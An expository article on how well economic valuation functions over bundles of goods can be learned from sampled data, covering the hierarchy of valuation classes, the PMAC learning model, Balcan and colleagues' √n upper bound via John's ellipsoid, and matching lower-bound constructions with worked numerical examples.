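# How well economic valuation functions can be learned from data on agents' preferences

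## What is a valuation function, and what does it mean to learn one?

A valuation function gives the amount of money that each possible combination of goods is worth to one agent. If n distinct items are on sale, a bundle is any set of them, and v(S) is the agent's value for bundle S. Economists use valuations to model shoppers who choose packages, and bidders in combinatorial auctions, where a seller offers many items at once and accepts bids on combinations. Spectrum licences, pollution permits and airport landing slots are typical examples of such items. Most of this literature assumes that the seller knows either the valuation or the distribution it is drawn from. *Learning Valuation Functions* (Balcan, Constantin and colleagues, 2011) instead considers a company that must work out the valuation from records of past purchases and perhaps some survey answers.

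By convention, the empty bundle is worth nothing, and adding an item to a bundle never lowers v, because the agent can always throw away an item it doesn't want. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan, 2002) also states the assumptions that the agent's utility is measured in money and that the agent cares only about the items it receives.

Suppose an outdoor shop knows that a customer would pay 200 for a tent with a stove, 50 for the stove alone, and 60 for a lamp with a folding chair. The shop wants to price a new package, the tent with the lamp. If all the shop knows about v is that adding items never lowers it, these records don't restrict the package's value. No recorded bundle contains both the tent and the lamp, so the value has no upper limit, and no recorded bundle lies inside the package, so the value could be zero.

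Asking the customer to value every bundle is feasible only in a tiny shop. With n items there are 2^n bundles, counting the empty one. For 50 items that is about 1.1 quadrillion, and a customer who answered one question per second would need some 36 million years. Finding even one value can take a lot of work. *Active Value Querying to Minimize Additive Error in Subadditive Set Function Learning* (Černý, Úradník and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a machine-learning model whose "items" are input features, where finding the value of one set of features may mean retraining much of the model. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) describes how auction bidders who cannot bid on every bundle waste effort on bundles they will not win and miss others that they would have won.

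Any learner sees only a vanishing share of the table of bundle values, and to fill in the rest it must assume some relationship between the values of different bundles. Blum and colleagues mention a collector who would pay $100 for a complete set but at most $50 if even one piece is missing. A learner could not infer the $100 from records of incomplete sets, however many it had.

### Complementarity, and the classes that exclude it

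The collector's valuation has complementarity, meaning that a combination is worth more than the total value of its parts taken separately. A left shoe and a right shoe are the extreme case. Lehmann and colleagues describe a diner who would pay $40 for a tournedos Rossini with a bottle of Château Lafite but only $10 for either alone. They also give an example of the opposite case, substitutes, in which a shopper would pay $10 for a blue shirt or a red one and still only $10 for both.

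The standard classes all exclude complementarity, at least in the sense that for any bundles S and T

v(S ∪ T) ≤ v(S) + v(T).

A valuation with this property is subadditive. The outdoor shop example shows how subadditivity helps a learner. The tent and stove are worth 200 together and the stove alone is worth at most 50, so the tent, and any package containing it, is worth at least 150. The tent and lamp together are worth no more than the sum of the values of the two recorded pairs, 200 + 60 = 260. Their value, which could otherwise have been anything, must therefore lie between 150 and 260.

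Real buyers may not satisfy the inequality. Lehmann and colleagues say it is unclear how far the assumption holds in practice, though they think it often does. Balcan and colleagues contrast skis and snowboards, which can replace each other, with skis and ski boots, which cannot, though a sports shop sells all three. The results for these classes therefore describe buyers in markets without strongly paired goods, or buyers who already own the other half of the pair.

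Within the subadditive valuations Lehmann and colleagues established a strict chain:

OXS ⊂ gross substitutes ⊂ submodular ⊂ XOS ⊂ subadditive.

An algorithm that works for a class of valuations also works for every smaller class it contains, and an impossibility proof for a class also applies to every larger class that contains it.

**Unit-demand and OXS.** The simplest valuation is additive: a bundle is worth the sum of its items. Almost as simple is unit-demand, where a bundle is worth as much as its single best item. A traveller who needs one hotel room and values three rooms at 120, 90 and 60 values all three together at 120. An OXS valuation combines several unit-demand valuations and divides the bundle among them in the best way. Balcan and colleagues use a traveller who needs a plane ticket, a hotel room and a rental car, and who adds up the best of each. The division takes some thought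 when one item could serve two purposes. Say a household has two members, Ana and Ben. A bicycle is worth 10 to Ana and 6 to Ben, and a scooter 8 to Ana and 3 to Ben. The pair is worth 14 to the household, since giving Ben the bicycle and Ana the scooter beats the reverse, which yields 13. (The odd name abbreviates "OR of XORs of singletons", from the languages in which bidders write their bids: XOR takes the best of several offers and OR adds offers up.)

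Suppose every item has a price and the agent buys the bundle with the largest surplus, which is its value minus its price. The agent's valuation is **gross substitutes** if raising the prices of some items never makes the agent drop an item whose price stayed the same. For example, a customer who wanted a snowboard still wants it when skis become more expensive. Economists care about this class because it is almost exactly the class of valuations that guarantees market-clearing prices for individual items.

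Checking every price vector is impractical, but an equivalent test uses only values. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) states it for submodular functions. The test applies to any three items and any bundle the agent already holds. Each item gives one sum, which is the value it would add to the bundle plus the value the other two would add together. The largest of the three sums must occur at least twice.

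Here is a valuation that passes. There are four items a, b, c and d. Each alone is worth 10, the pairs {a, c} and {b, d} are worth 15, and every other bundle of two or more is worth 19. For a, b and c with nothing yet in hand the sums are

- v(a) + v({b, c}) = 29
- v(b) + v({a, c}) = 25
- v(c) + v({a, b}) = 29

and the maximum occurs twice, as it does for the other triples. Yet this valuation is not OXS. Suppose some collection of unit-demand valuations produced it. Each item gets its 10 from one member of the collection, and it has to be the same member for all four items, because two different members would make some pair worth 20. Now {a, c} is worth only 15, so every other member gives a and c at most 5 each, and {b, d} puts the same limit on b and d. That leaves at most 10 + 5 = 15 for {a, b}, which should be worth 19.

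**Submodular.** An item's marginal value is the amount it adds to a bundle. A valuation is submodular if an item never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one inside it, a property economists call diminishing returns. For example, suppose a buyer with a budget limit of 4 values items 1, 2 and 3 at 2, 2 and 4. Any two items together are worth 4, and so are all three. This valuation is submodular but violates gross substitutes. At prices 0, 1 and 2, the buyer takes items 1 and 2, for a surplus of 3. If the price of item 1 rises to 2, the best purchase is item 3 alone, with a surplus of 2, so the buyer drops item 2 even though its price hasn't changed. The valuation also fails the three-item test, since the sums are 6, 6 and 8.

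The class of submodular valuations is much larger than the class of gross substitutes valuations. Lehmann and colleagues treat each valuation as a point in a space with one coordinate per non-empty bundle, and show that with three or more items, the gross substitutes valuations have zero volume in that space. This is plausible because the test for gross substitutes requires an exact tie, which almost any small change in the values would break. Submodular valuations have positive volume, because one can start from v(S) = 1 − 2^(−|S|), where |S| is the number of items in S, and shift the values slightly and independently without losing diminishing returns.

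An XOS valuation is the maximum of several additive valuations, called clauses. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a traveller choosing a destination. At the coast, swimming is worth 5 and dining is worth 2. In the mountains, skiing is worth 6 and dining is worth 3. A voucher book for all three activities is worth max(7, 9) = 9, and one for swimming and dining is worth max(7, 3) = 7.

Every submodular valuation has this form, though the representation can be enormous. One construction uses a clause for each of the n! orderings of the items, in which an item's weight is the value it adds when the items arrive in that order. A clause whose ordering begins with the items of S gives S exactly its value, and diminishing returns ensure that no other clause gives S more. However, some valuations of this form are not submodular. Suppose there are three items, and any one or two of them are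 worth 2, while all three together are worth 3. The second item adds nothing and the third adds 1, so returns do not diminish. Four clauses can represent this valuation: three that each give a different item weight 2 and the others weight 0, and one that gives every item weight 1.

**Subadditive.** Finally, consider a valuation in which any one of three items is worth 2, any two are worth 3 and all three are worth 5. It is subadditive because the parts of a bundle are never worth less in total than the whole. It is not XOS, because some clause would have to give the three items a total of 5. The two highest item values in that clause would then add up to at least 10/3, which is more than the 3 that a pair is worth.

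XOS valuations are also called "fractionally subadditive", and the same example illustrates why. Each item appears in two of the three pairs, so taking half of each pair covers every item exactly once, at a total value of 4.5. Fractional subadditivity would cap the value of the whole at 4.5, but the whole is worth 5, so this valuation is not XOS.

Under this last valuation, an agent who already holds one item gains 1 from either of the others but 3 from both, so complementarity appears once the agent owns something. Lehmann and colleagues show that submodular valuations are exactly those in which no complementarity appears whatever the agent already holds, and they argue that submodularity is therefore the right formal version of "no complements". Their argument seems right for the economics, but the broader classes still matter for learning because positive results for them cover more buyers.

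Coverage functions and matroid rank functions are both submodular, but neither family is a link in the chain. In a coverage function, each item covers a set of weighted points, and a bundle is worth the total weight it covers. Spectrum licences are a natural example. If one licence reaches 5 million people, another reaches 4 million, and 2 million live in both areas, the two together are worth 7 million. The budget-limited buyer above also has a coverage function, with item 1 covering a point of weight 2, item 2 covering a different point of weight 2, and item 3 covering both. So a coverage function need not be gross substitutes.

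A matroid is a family of "independent" sets in which removing items from an independent set leaves it independent, and a smaller independent set can always gain some item from a larger one and stay independent. The rank of a bundle is the size of the largest independent set inside it. For example, three cables might connect three offices in a triangle, with a set of cables counted as independent if it contains no loop. One cable has rank 1, any two have rank 2, and all three also have rank 2 because the third closes a loop. This rank function is not a coverage function. Any two cables are worth the sum of their separate values, so in a coverage function they would share no points, and all three would be worth 3.

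According to Balcan and Harvey (2010), in *Submodular Functions*, the matroid rank functions are exactly the submodular valuations with whole-number values in which each added item adds 0 or 1. Balkanski and Paes Leme (2018), in *On the Construction of Substitutes*, prove that they are also exactly the gross substitutes valuations with that property. The two classes, which otherwise differ greatly, are therefore the same under this restriction. The hardest submodular examples for learners are matroid rank functions, so learners still face them even in the better-behaved gross substitutes class.

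### How the learning question arose

Learning theory was applied to economic behaviour before it was applied to preferences over bundles. In *Learnability and Rationality of Choice*, Kalai (2001) considered choice functions, which pick one alternative from every set on offer, and asked whether a few observed choices are enough to predict the others. They are enough if the choices follow a single ranking of N alternatives. The journal version, Kalai (2003), shows that the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to N. Kalai also conjectured that choices which genuinely aggregate the preferences of a large society are never learnable.

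A ranking is far simpler than a valuation, and work on valuations began in auction design. The task there was preference elicitation, which means asking bidders questions until the auctioneer knows enough to divide the goods. Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm adapted an algorithm for learning logical formulas to this task in *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*. Blum and colleagues then worked out the general correspondence between preference elicitation and learning. Asking a bidder what a bundle is worth is the same as making a "membership query" in learning theory, but the auctioneer's goal is a good division of the goods, which may not require learning the whole function. Lahaie and Parkes (2004) pursued the same connection in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*.

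Goemans and colleagues (2009) asked instead for an approximation to a submodular function that holds at every one of the 2^n bundles. The learner could choose its questions but could ask only polynomially many. Balcan and Harvey (2011) gave the learner random observations instead, and required the approximation to hold only on most bundles. Balcan, Constantin and colleagues (2012) extended this model to the other classes in the chain, and to buyers who reveal only whether they accept a price.

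### PMAC learning

Balcan and Harvey's model is PMAC learning, for "probably mostly approximately correct". Bundles S₁, …, S_m arrive independently from a distribution D that the learner does not know, each with its true value. From these the learner produces a prediction function f. A class of valuations is PMAC-learnable with approximation factor α if some algorithm achieves, for every valuation v in the class and every distribution D,

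Pr over the sample [ Pr over a new S from D [ f(S) ≤ v(S) ≤ α·f(S) ] ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where both the number of samples m and the running time are polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

The prediction f(S) for a bundle S is good if the true value lies between f(S) and α times f(S) ("approximately"). At least a share 1 − ε of new bundles must get good predictions ("mostly"). The sample might be unrepresentative, for instance the same bundle a thousand times, so the learner is allowed to fail altogether with probability at most δ ("probably"). With α = 2, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a shop has at least a 99% chance of learning a function that is right to within a factor of two on at least 95% of new bundles.

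In the shop's case, predicting 150 for the tent and lamp is safe with α = 260/150, or about 1.73. Placing the prediction below the true value is only a convention. Multiplying f by √α limits the error to a factor of √α in either direction. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, instead place the prediction above the true value and write the factor as a number below 1, which gives an equivalent guarantee.

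The definition draws new bundles from the same distribution D as the old ones, so the guarantee doesn't cover bundles that D rarely produces, including a package unlike anything the shop has sold. The definition also requires the algorithm to succeed for every D. This makes a positive result very strong, but it also means that negative results may depend on distributions no shop would ever see.

PAC learning, the older model that Leslie Valiant introduced, is the special case α = 1, where the prediction must be exactly right on most bundles. This requirement suits yes-or-no questions but is too strict for amounts of money, because it counts a prediction of 199.99 for a bundle worth 200 as an error like any other.

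The usual alternative for numerical predictions is to average the error, either the absolute difference |f(S) − v(S)| or its square. Balcan and Harvey object that an average does not distinguish moderate error on many bundles from huge error on a few. Suppose there are 1,000 items and values run from 0 to 1,000. One predictor is off by 20 on half of all bundles and exact on the rest. Another is off by 1,000 on 1% of bundles and exact on the rest. Both have an average absolute error of 10. Their average squared errors differ, at 200 and 10,000, but this measure rates the predictor that is exact on 99% of bundles as fifty times worse. Under PMAC, the second predictor achieves α = 1 with ε = 0.01. The first predictor's performance depends on the size of the true values. If the bundles it gets wrong are worth 900, an error of 20 hardly matters. If they are worth 1 and it predicts 21, it is wrong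 by a factor of 21 on half of all bundles.

A ratio also holds low-value and high-value bundles to the same standard, and it is the same whether values are measured in dollars or cents. However, it is strict at zero, because a bundle worth nothing must get a prediction of exactly zero. PMAC also doesn't limit how wrong f may be on the share ε of bundles that it gets wrong, which is a serious problem for anyone who plans to pick the bundle with the highest predicted value.

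Černý and colleagues still prefer absolute error for subadditive functions, partly because the known guarantees on ratios are discouraging. They track the gap between the highest and lowest functions that fit the data, which for the tent and lamp is 260 − 150 = 110. They acknowledge that ratios are the natural choice when the learned function will be used in an approximation algorithm whose own guarantee is a ratio. A shop owner forecasting next month's revenue would probably rather know the error in money.

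### Why learning can fail

The data may not determine what a bundle is worth. In the outdoor shop, an additive customer who values the tent at 150, the stove at 50, the chair at 60 and the lamp at nothing fits all three records, and she values the tent and lamp together at 150. Another customer needs one big item and one small one, so she counts only the more valuable of the tent (200) and stove (50), and of the lamp (60) and chair (60 or less). She fits the same three records but values the tent and lamp together at 260. Both customers are OXS, the narrowest class in the chain, so choosing a smaller class from the chain would not have helped, and no amount of computation can distinguish the two customers from these records. A limit that rests on this kind of ambiguity is an information-theoretic lower bound. To rule out PMAC learning, the ambiguity has to affect a substantial share of the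 bundles drawn from D, which takes a much more careful construction than this example.

In other cases the data are sufficient, but finding the function is hard. Suppose b bits are enough to write down any valuation in the class, so that there are at most 2^b candidates. A candidate that is wrong on more than a share ε of bundles agrees with m random samples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Summing this bound over all candidates shows that once m reaches (b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε, every candidate that fits the data is wrong on at most a share ε of bundles, with probability at least 1 − δ. For b = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that takes about 14,000 samples, a modest number for a retailer. But the obvious way to find a candidate that fits is to try all 2^1,000. Balcan and colleagues point out that XOS valuations with a polynomial number of clauses would be straightforward to learn with unlimited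 computing time, so the achievement there is a fast algorithm.

That calculation relied on the valuation having a short description, and some valuations have none. A sketch is a description of polynomial size that approximates a valuation on every bundle. Since b bits can encode only 2^b descriptions, a class with too many substantially different members must contain some without a sketch. Balcan and Harvey proved that matroid rank functions are such a class, and therefore so are gross substitutes valuations, which answered an open question in economics. More samples would not remove this obstacle, because even an agent who knew such a valuation perfectly could not communicate it, even roughly, in a message of polynomial length.

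A valuation that has no sketch can still be learnable in the PMAC sense, because a sketch has to work on every bundle, while a PMAC learner may be wrong on a few. For example, Balcan and Harvey's algorithm learns matroid rank functions to within a constant factor when each item enters the observed bundles independently of the others, even though some of those functions have no sketch.

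## How well can subadditive and XOS valuations be learned from samples?

Balcan and colleagues proved that, in the PMAC model, a learner can use polynomially many random samples to predict any XOS valuation over n items to within a factor of about √n, and any subadditive valuation to within about √n·log n. No algorithm, however long it runs, can improve on √n by more than a logarithmic factor. If a shop sells 100 items, the learner can predict an XOS customer's values to within a factor of about ten on most bundles. That is too loose for setting prices, but it is a guarantee for the worst possible customer and distribution, and an actual customer may be much easier to predict.

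The proof of the upper bound first shows that a formula with only n adjustable numbers comes within a factor of √n of any XOS valuation on every bundle, and then shows how to find suitable numbers from the samples.

### From an XOS valuation to an ellipsoid

Suppose each item i has a price x_i ≥ 0, and write x(S) for the total price of bundle S. Let P be the set of all price lists under which no bundle costs more than it is worth:

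P = { x ≥ 0 : x(S) ≤ v(S) for every bundle S }.

A price list is a point in n-dimensional space, and each bundle contributes one linear inequality, so P is a polyhedron. For an XOS valuation, P determines v completely, because

v(T) = max { x(T) : x in P } for every bundle T.

By the definition of P, no price list in it can give T more than v(T). The weights of the clause that gives T its value add up to v(T) on T. Since v is the maximum over all clauses, this clause gives no bundle more than v does, so its weights form a price list in P.

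Badanidiyuru, Dobzinski and colleagues (2011), in *Sketching Valuation Functions*, point out that XOS valuations are exactly the valuations with this property. The earlier subadditive valuation, in which one item is worth 2, two are worth 3 and all three are worth 5, lacks it. The prices of any two items can add up to at most 3, so the prices of all three can add up to at most 4.5, which is less than 5.

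P may have an enormous number of faces, one for each bundle in the worst case. The next step replaces it with a much simpler shape. P lies entirely in the region where all coordinates are non-negative, so first reflect it in every coordinate axis to get a symmetric body K, which contains x whenever P contains (|x₁|, …, |x_n|). This doesn't change the maximum of x(T), because a negative price only lowers the total. A theorem that Fritz John proved in 1948 then applies: if E is the ellipsoid of largest volume inside K, then

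E ⊆ K ⊆ √n·E,

where √n·E is the same ellipsoid enlarged √n times in every direction.

Goemans, Harvey and colleagues, in *Approximating Submodular Functions Everywhere*, prove the theorem by showing that E could otherwise grow. Rescale the space so that E is a ball of radius 1, and suppose K contains a point z at a distance d greater than √n from the centre. By symmetry K also contains −z, and by convexity it contains everything between those two points and the ball. Now stretch the ball by a factor of d/√n in the direction of z, and shrink it in every other direction by a factor of

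√( d²(n − 1) / (n(d² − 1)) ).

The new ellipsoid still fits inside K and has a larger volume. In two dimensions with d = 2, for example, one axis is multiplied by 1.41 and the other by 0.82, so the area grows by about 15%. This contradicts the choice of E as the largest ellipsoid in K, so K has no such point.

Changing the sign of any coordinate maps K to itself. K has only one largest ellipsoid, so the same change must map E to itself, and the axes of E must line up with the coordinate axes. This means that E has the form

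x₁²/c₁ + … + x_n²/c_n ≤ 1

for some positive numbers c₁, …, c_n. (Items that are worth nothing get c_i = 0 and drop out of the geometry.) By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest value of x(S) on this ellipsoid is the square root of the sum of c_i over the items in S. Write c(S) for that sum. Since K lies between E and √n·E, the maximum over K lies between the maxima over those two ellipsoids:

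√c(S) ≤ v(S) ≤ √n·√c(S) for every bundle S.

Goemans and colleagues proved this for submodular valuations. Balcan and colleagues observed that the argument uses only the fact that v is a maximum over P, so it works for every XOS valuation.

### Why the formula needs a square root

For example, a unit-demand customer who values each item at 1 also values every non-empty bundle at 1. P then consists of the price lists whose total is at most 1. With two items, K is a diamond, and the largest circle inside it has radius 1/√2. With n items, the largest ball inside K has radius 1/√n, so every c_i equals 1/n and the formula gives √(|S|/n). This is exactly right for the bundle of all items, but for a single item it gives 1/√n, which is too low by a factor of √n.

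A linear function does much worse. If it never exceeds the valuation, its weights over all n items add up to at most 1, so some item worth 1 has a weight of at most 1/n, a loss of a factor of n. With 100 items, the square root of a linear function comes within a factor of 10 on every bundle, while every linear function is off by a factor of at least 100 on some bundle. Balcan and colleagues sometimes write that a linear function approximates XOS valuations within about √n. More precisely, as in their first claim, the square root of a linear function does so. Equivalently, a linear function approximates the square of the valuation within a factor of n.

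A cube root would lose only n^(1/3) for this customer, but it would lose more for an additive customer who also values each item at 1. The formula must give each item at most 1, so every c_i is at most 1, and the cube root gives all n items together at most n^(1/3). They are worth n, so the loss is n^(2/3). In general, a p-th root loses n^(1/p) for the first customer and n^(1 − 1/p) for the second. The square root is a compromise that makes the two losses equal.

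### The learning algorithm

Since suitable numbers c_i are known to exist, the learner doesn't have to find the ellipsoid and can search for any numbers that fit the samples. Balcan and colleagues do this with a method that Balcan and Harvey had introduced for submodular functions. This method turns the problem into separating two sets of points by a plane.

Squaring the inequality above gives c(S) ≤ v(S)² ≤ n·c(S). Each bundle S gives two points in n + 1 dimensions. Their first n coordinates are zeros and ones that record which items S contains, and their last coordinate is a height, which is v(S)² for the lower point and (n + ε)·v(S)² for the upper point. The plane whose height at S is (n + ε/2)·c(S) passes between the two points whenever v(S) is positive. It is above the lower point because n·c(S) ≥ v(S)², and below the upper point because c(S) ≤ v(S)². The learner looks for a separating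 plane as follows.

1. For each sampled bundle with a positive value, flip a fair coin. On heads keep the lower point and label it positive. On tails keep the upper point and label it negative.
2. By linear programming, find a weight h_i for each item such that the plane with height h(S), the sum of the weights in S, lies above all the positive points and below all the negative ones.
3. For any bundle S, predict f(S) = √( h(S)/(n + ε) ).

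If the plane passes between the two points for a new bundle S, then v(S)² < h(S) < (n + ε)·v(S)². The prediction f(S) = √(h(S)/(n + ε)) then satisfies f(S) < v(S) < √(n + ε)·f(S), so it is within a factor of √(n + ε) of the true value.

The outdoor shop from the previous section has four items, so the factor is about 2. In its records, the tent and stove together are worth 200, the stove alone 50, and the lamp and chair together 60. To show what the plane does, suppose the learner keeps both points for each record. The weights of the tent and stove must then add up to between 40,000 and 160,000, the stove's weight must be between 2,500 and 10,000, and the weights of the lamp and chair must add up to between 3,600 and 14,400. One solution is 76,000 for the tent, 4,000 for the stove, and 3,600 each for the lamp and chair. The prediction for the tent and lamp together is √(79,600/4), or about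 141, which is within the factor of 2 if the true value is between 141 and 282. The true value must be in that range, because subadditivity and the records limit it to between 150 and 260.

Another solution gives the tent 31,000, the stove 9,900, the lamp 100 and the chair 7,000. It fits the records equally well but predicts 88 for the same package, which allows a value of at most 176. If the customer would really pay 260, the prediction is too low. Three records are too few to rule out planes like this one, and the guarantee applies only when the sample is large enough.

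The coin flip discards half of what each record shows, but it produces the independent labelled points that the standard theorem about learning separating planes requires. Two points from the same bundle would not be independent. The loss is small. If the plane misses the gap above some bundle, at least one of the bundle's two points is on the wrong side, and the coin selects that point with probability at least one half. A plane that misplaces a share ε/2 of the coin-selected points therefore gives bad predictions on at most a share ε of bundles.

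A plane of this kind has about n adjustable numbers, so the required sample grows roughly in proportion to n. Balcan and colleagues use

m = (16n/ε)·log( n/(δε) )

samples, and they show that with probability at least 1 − 3δ the predictions are good on all but a share 3ε of bundles. Suppose a shop with 50 items wants good predictions on 95% of bundles with 99% confidence. Setting ε = 1/60 and δ = 1/300, with natural logarithms, the formula asks for about 660,000 samples, in return for a factor of about 7. That is a lot of data about one customer. The constant 16 comes from a convenient proof, and a smaller sample might do as well in practice.

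Badanidiyuru and colleagues reach similar sample sizes by applying the previous section's counting argument to sketches. If every valuation in a class has a sketch with factor α, a learner with unlimited computing time can achieve that factor from samples. For XOS valuations, the separating plane makes the search fast.

Bundles worth nothing need separate treatment, because their two points coincide at height zero, so no plane can pass between them, and the learner must predict their value exactly. Subadditivity solves most of this problem. If a customer would pay nothing for a fishing rod with a net, and nothing for a net with bait, then all three together are also worth nothing to her, and so is any part of them. The learner collects all the items that appear in sampled bundles worth nothing, sets their weights h_i to zero, and predicts zero for every bundle of these items. A separating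 plane still exists, because an item worth nothing has c_i = 0 anyway.

The learner can still make mistakes on worthless bundles that contain an item outside this collection. But each time such a bundle is sampled, the collection gains at least one item, which can happen at most n times. While these bundles have total probability above ε, the next log(n/δ)/ε samples will include one with probability at least 1 − δ/n. So after n·log(n/δ)/ε samples, their total probability is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample size above is large enough for this.

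### The extra logarithm for subadditive valuations

For a subadditive valuation, the maximum of x(T) over P may fall short of v(T), as it did with 4.5 and 5. Call this maximum v*(T). It is an XOS valuation that never exceeds v, and no XOS valuation below v comes closer, since the clauses of any such valuation are price lists in P. *Multidimensional Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design* (2025) describes the same best approximation through a linear program for fractional covers. The learner's guarantee then depends on how far v* can fall below v, and the answer is by at most the factor

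H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

which is close to ln n + 0.58.

The proof constructs prices for the items in a given bundle T, all of which start unpriced. Each step picks the bundle inside T with the smallest ratio of value to number of unpriced items, and gives each of its unpriced items a price equal to that ratio. The steps repeat until every item in T has a price. The prices sum to the total value of the picked bundles. These bundles cover T, so by subadditivity the sum is at least v(T).

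These prices may be too high for P, but by a factor of at most H_n. When k items of a bundle S inside T still have no price, picking S would cost v(S)/k per item. The procedure always picks the option with the lowest cost per item, so the next item of S receives a price of at most v(S)/k. Adding these limits for k from the number of items in S down to 1 shows that S costs at most H_n·v(S) in total. Dividing every price by H_n therefore puts the list inside P, and T still costs at least v(T)/H_n.

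This approximation came from auction theory. Bhawalkar and Roughgarden (2011), in *Welfare Guarantees for Combinatorial Auctions with Item Bidding*, studied auctions that sell each item separately to subadditive bidders. Balcan and colleagues cite them for the logarithmic factor. *q-Partitioning Valuations* (2023) extends the result to a hierarchy of classes, indexed by q, between the XOS and subadditive valuations, where the loss grows with the harmonic number of q − 1.

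The logarithm is unavoidable with an XOS approximation. We can see why by considering a customer who can buy the same items elsewhere, but only in fixed packages that cost 1 each. The customer values a bundle at the smallest number of packages that together cover it. Such a valuation is always subadditive, and Badanidiyuru and colleagues show that every subadditive valuation has this form if the packages can have different prices.

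Now suppose there are 1,023 items, one for each non-empty subset of ten features, and 1,023 packages, also one for each non-empty subset. The package for subset U contains every item that shares an odd number of features with U. Any nine packages miss at least one item, while ten well-chosen packages cover everything, so all the items together are worth 10. But each item belongs to exactly 512 packages, so taking 1/512 of every package covers each item exactly once, at a total cost of 1,023/512, which is just under 2. An XOS valuation that never exceeds v can't value all the items together at more than the cost of a fractional cover, so it gives them less than 2, which is too low by a factor of more than 5. With 2^k − 1 items, the same construction gives a factor of more than k/2.

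To learn a subadditive valuation, the learner runs the same algorithm with n·H_n² in place of n, which gives an approximation factor of about √n·H_n. For 10,000 items that is roughly 980, compared with 100 for an XOS valuation. Subadditive valuations may not be this much harder to learn, because the extra factor comes from approximating them by XOS valuations. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012) describes the same problem for the auctions that Bhawalkar and Roughgarden studied, where any analysis that goes through XOS valuations incurs a logarithmic factor and avoiding it requires a direct proof. A direct argument might help with learning too.

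### Why no algorithm can do much better

A customer might have a very long list of favourite bundles, each containing about √n items, and value any bundle S at the largest number of items it shares with a favourite. A favourite is therefore worth the number of items it contains, while a bundle that overlaps only slightly with each favourite is worth very little. This valuation is XOS, with one clause for each favourite that gives weight 1 to every item in that favourite.

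Balcan and colleagues choose the favourites from a large family of bundles, each with between √n/2 and 2√n items, in which no two bundles share more than log n items. They obtain the family by random choice, putting each item in each bundle independently with probability 1/√n. A bundle then has √n items on average, and two bundles share one item on average. Larger overlaps are so rare that, for large enough n, a family of n^((log log n)/3) bundles can avoid all overlaps above log n. The family's size eventually exceeds every polynomial in n because the exponent keeps growing.

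Next, a fair coin flip decides whether each bundle in the family is a favourite. A favourite is worth at least √n/2, and any other bundle in the family is worth at most log n. The distribution D draws bundles uniformly from the family. Polynomially many samples cover only a vanishing share of the family, and the coin flips for the sampled bundles carry no information about the others. For a prediction on an unseen bundle to be good in both cases, it must be at most log n, and α times it must be at least √n/2. So α must be at least √n/(2 log n). With any smaller factor, the learner makes bad predictions on about half of all new bundles.

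The value of an ordinary bundle is its largest overlap with a favourite, so its exact value might give a small hint about other bundles. Let L be the largest overlap between any two bundles in the family. Adding a clause for every set of L items, with weight 1 on each item in the set, removes this hint. The valuation is still XOS, but every ordinary bundle in the family is now worth exactly L, so the sample shows only which of the sampled bundles are favourites.

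The bound holds even if the learner knows the family and the distribution and has unlimited computing time. But it depends on a worst-case distribution concentrated on a chosen family of bundles. If every bundle were equally likely, members of the family would almost never appear, and the construction would not establish the bound. The family must also be larger than any polynomial number of samples, so the customer has a superpolynomial number of unrelated favourite bundles. It is hard to imagine a real shopper with such tastes. XOS valuations with few clauses can be learned more accurately. Requiring diminishing returns also rules out this customer, although Balcan and Harvey found a more intricate matroid construction that meets this requirement and is nearly as hard to learn.

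This argument works best with bundles of about √n items. Subadditivity puts the value of a bundle of s items between the value of its best item and s times that value, so when s is small, knowing the single items' values leaves little uncertainty. Two random bundles of s items share about s²/n items on average, so when s is large, a bundle is only about n/s times as large as its overlap with another. The two limits, s and n/s, are equal when s = √n. The first limit also makes the upper bound of little use for bundles much smaller than √n. For example, if a shop has 10,000 items and its customers buy ten at a time, the single items' values already determine the value of each purchase to within a factor of ten, so the general guarantee of a factor of 100 adds nothing.

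### The lower bound with 10,000 items

If bundles of exactly 100 items are drawn at random from 10,000 items, two bundles share one item on average, and the probability that they share 15 or more is about 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, from the hypergeometric distribution. A family of 1.6 million bundles contains about 1.28 trillion pairs, so by the union bound, the chance that any pair shares 15 or more items is at most about 5.5%. There are therefore families of 1.6 million bundles in which no two bundles share more than 14 items, and the same calculation allows up to about 6.8 million bundles.

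Suppose a learner has 100,000 samples from the smaller family. These cover at most 6.25% of the bundles. Any other bundle is equally likely to be a favourite, worth 100, or a non-favourite, worth at most 14. A prediction can be good in both cases only if α is at least 100/14, or about 7.1. If α is smaller, the learner's predictions will be bad on an average of at least 47% of new bundles.

The parameters in the proof by Balcan and colleagues would not work for a market of this size. Their union bound requires ln ln n to exceed 3, or more than about 530 million items. At that size, their family has only about n bundles, fewer than the number of samples their algorithm uses. It reaches n² bundles only when ln ln n is 6, or n is about 10^175. The theorem is about the limit of large n, so it is still correct, but a result about real markets needs a different family.

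Badanidiyuru and colleagues construct a large family of bundles with small overlaps without using randomness. They choose a prime number p whose square is at most n, the number of items. If p is 97, for example, they arrange 9,409 items in a grid with 97 columns and 97 rows and ignore the rest. A polynomial with whole-number coefficients, calculated modulo 97, picks one row in each column and so defines a bundle of 97 items. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree in at most d columns, so their bundles share at most d items. There are 97^(d+1) such polynomials.

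| Family | Items per bundle | Number of bundles | Largest overlap | Smallest possible α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bundles | 100 | 1.6 million | 14 | 7.1 |
| Polynomials, d = 2 | 97 | 912,673 | 2 | 48.5 |
| Polynomials, d = 3 | 97 | 88.5 million | 3 | 32.3 |
| Polynomials, d = 4 | 97 | 8.6 billion | 4 | 24.3 |

The last column applies to learners whose samples cover only a small part of the family, so the right row depends on the amount of data. To guarantee predictions within a factor of 100 on 95% of bundles, with 99% confidence, the algorithm of Balcan and colleagues would use about 180 million samples here, according to the formula in its proof. That many samples would cover about 2% of the family with d = 4, so no algorithm can guarantee a factor below 24 from them. The upper and lower bounds therefore differ by a factor of about four at this size.

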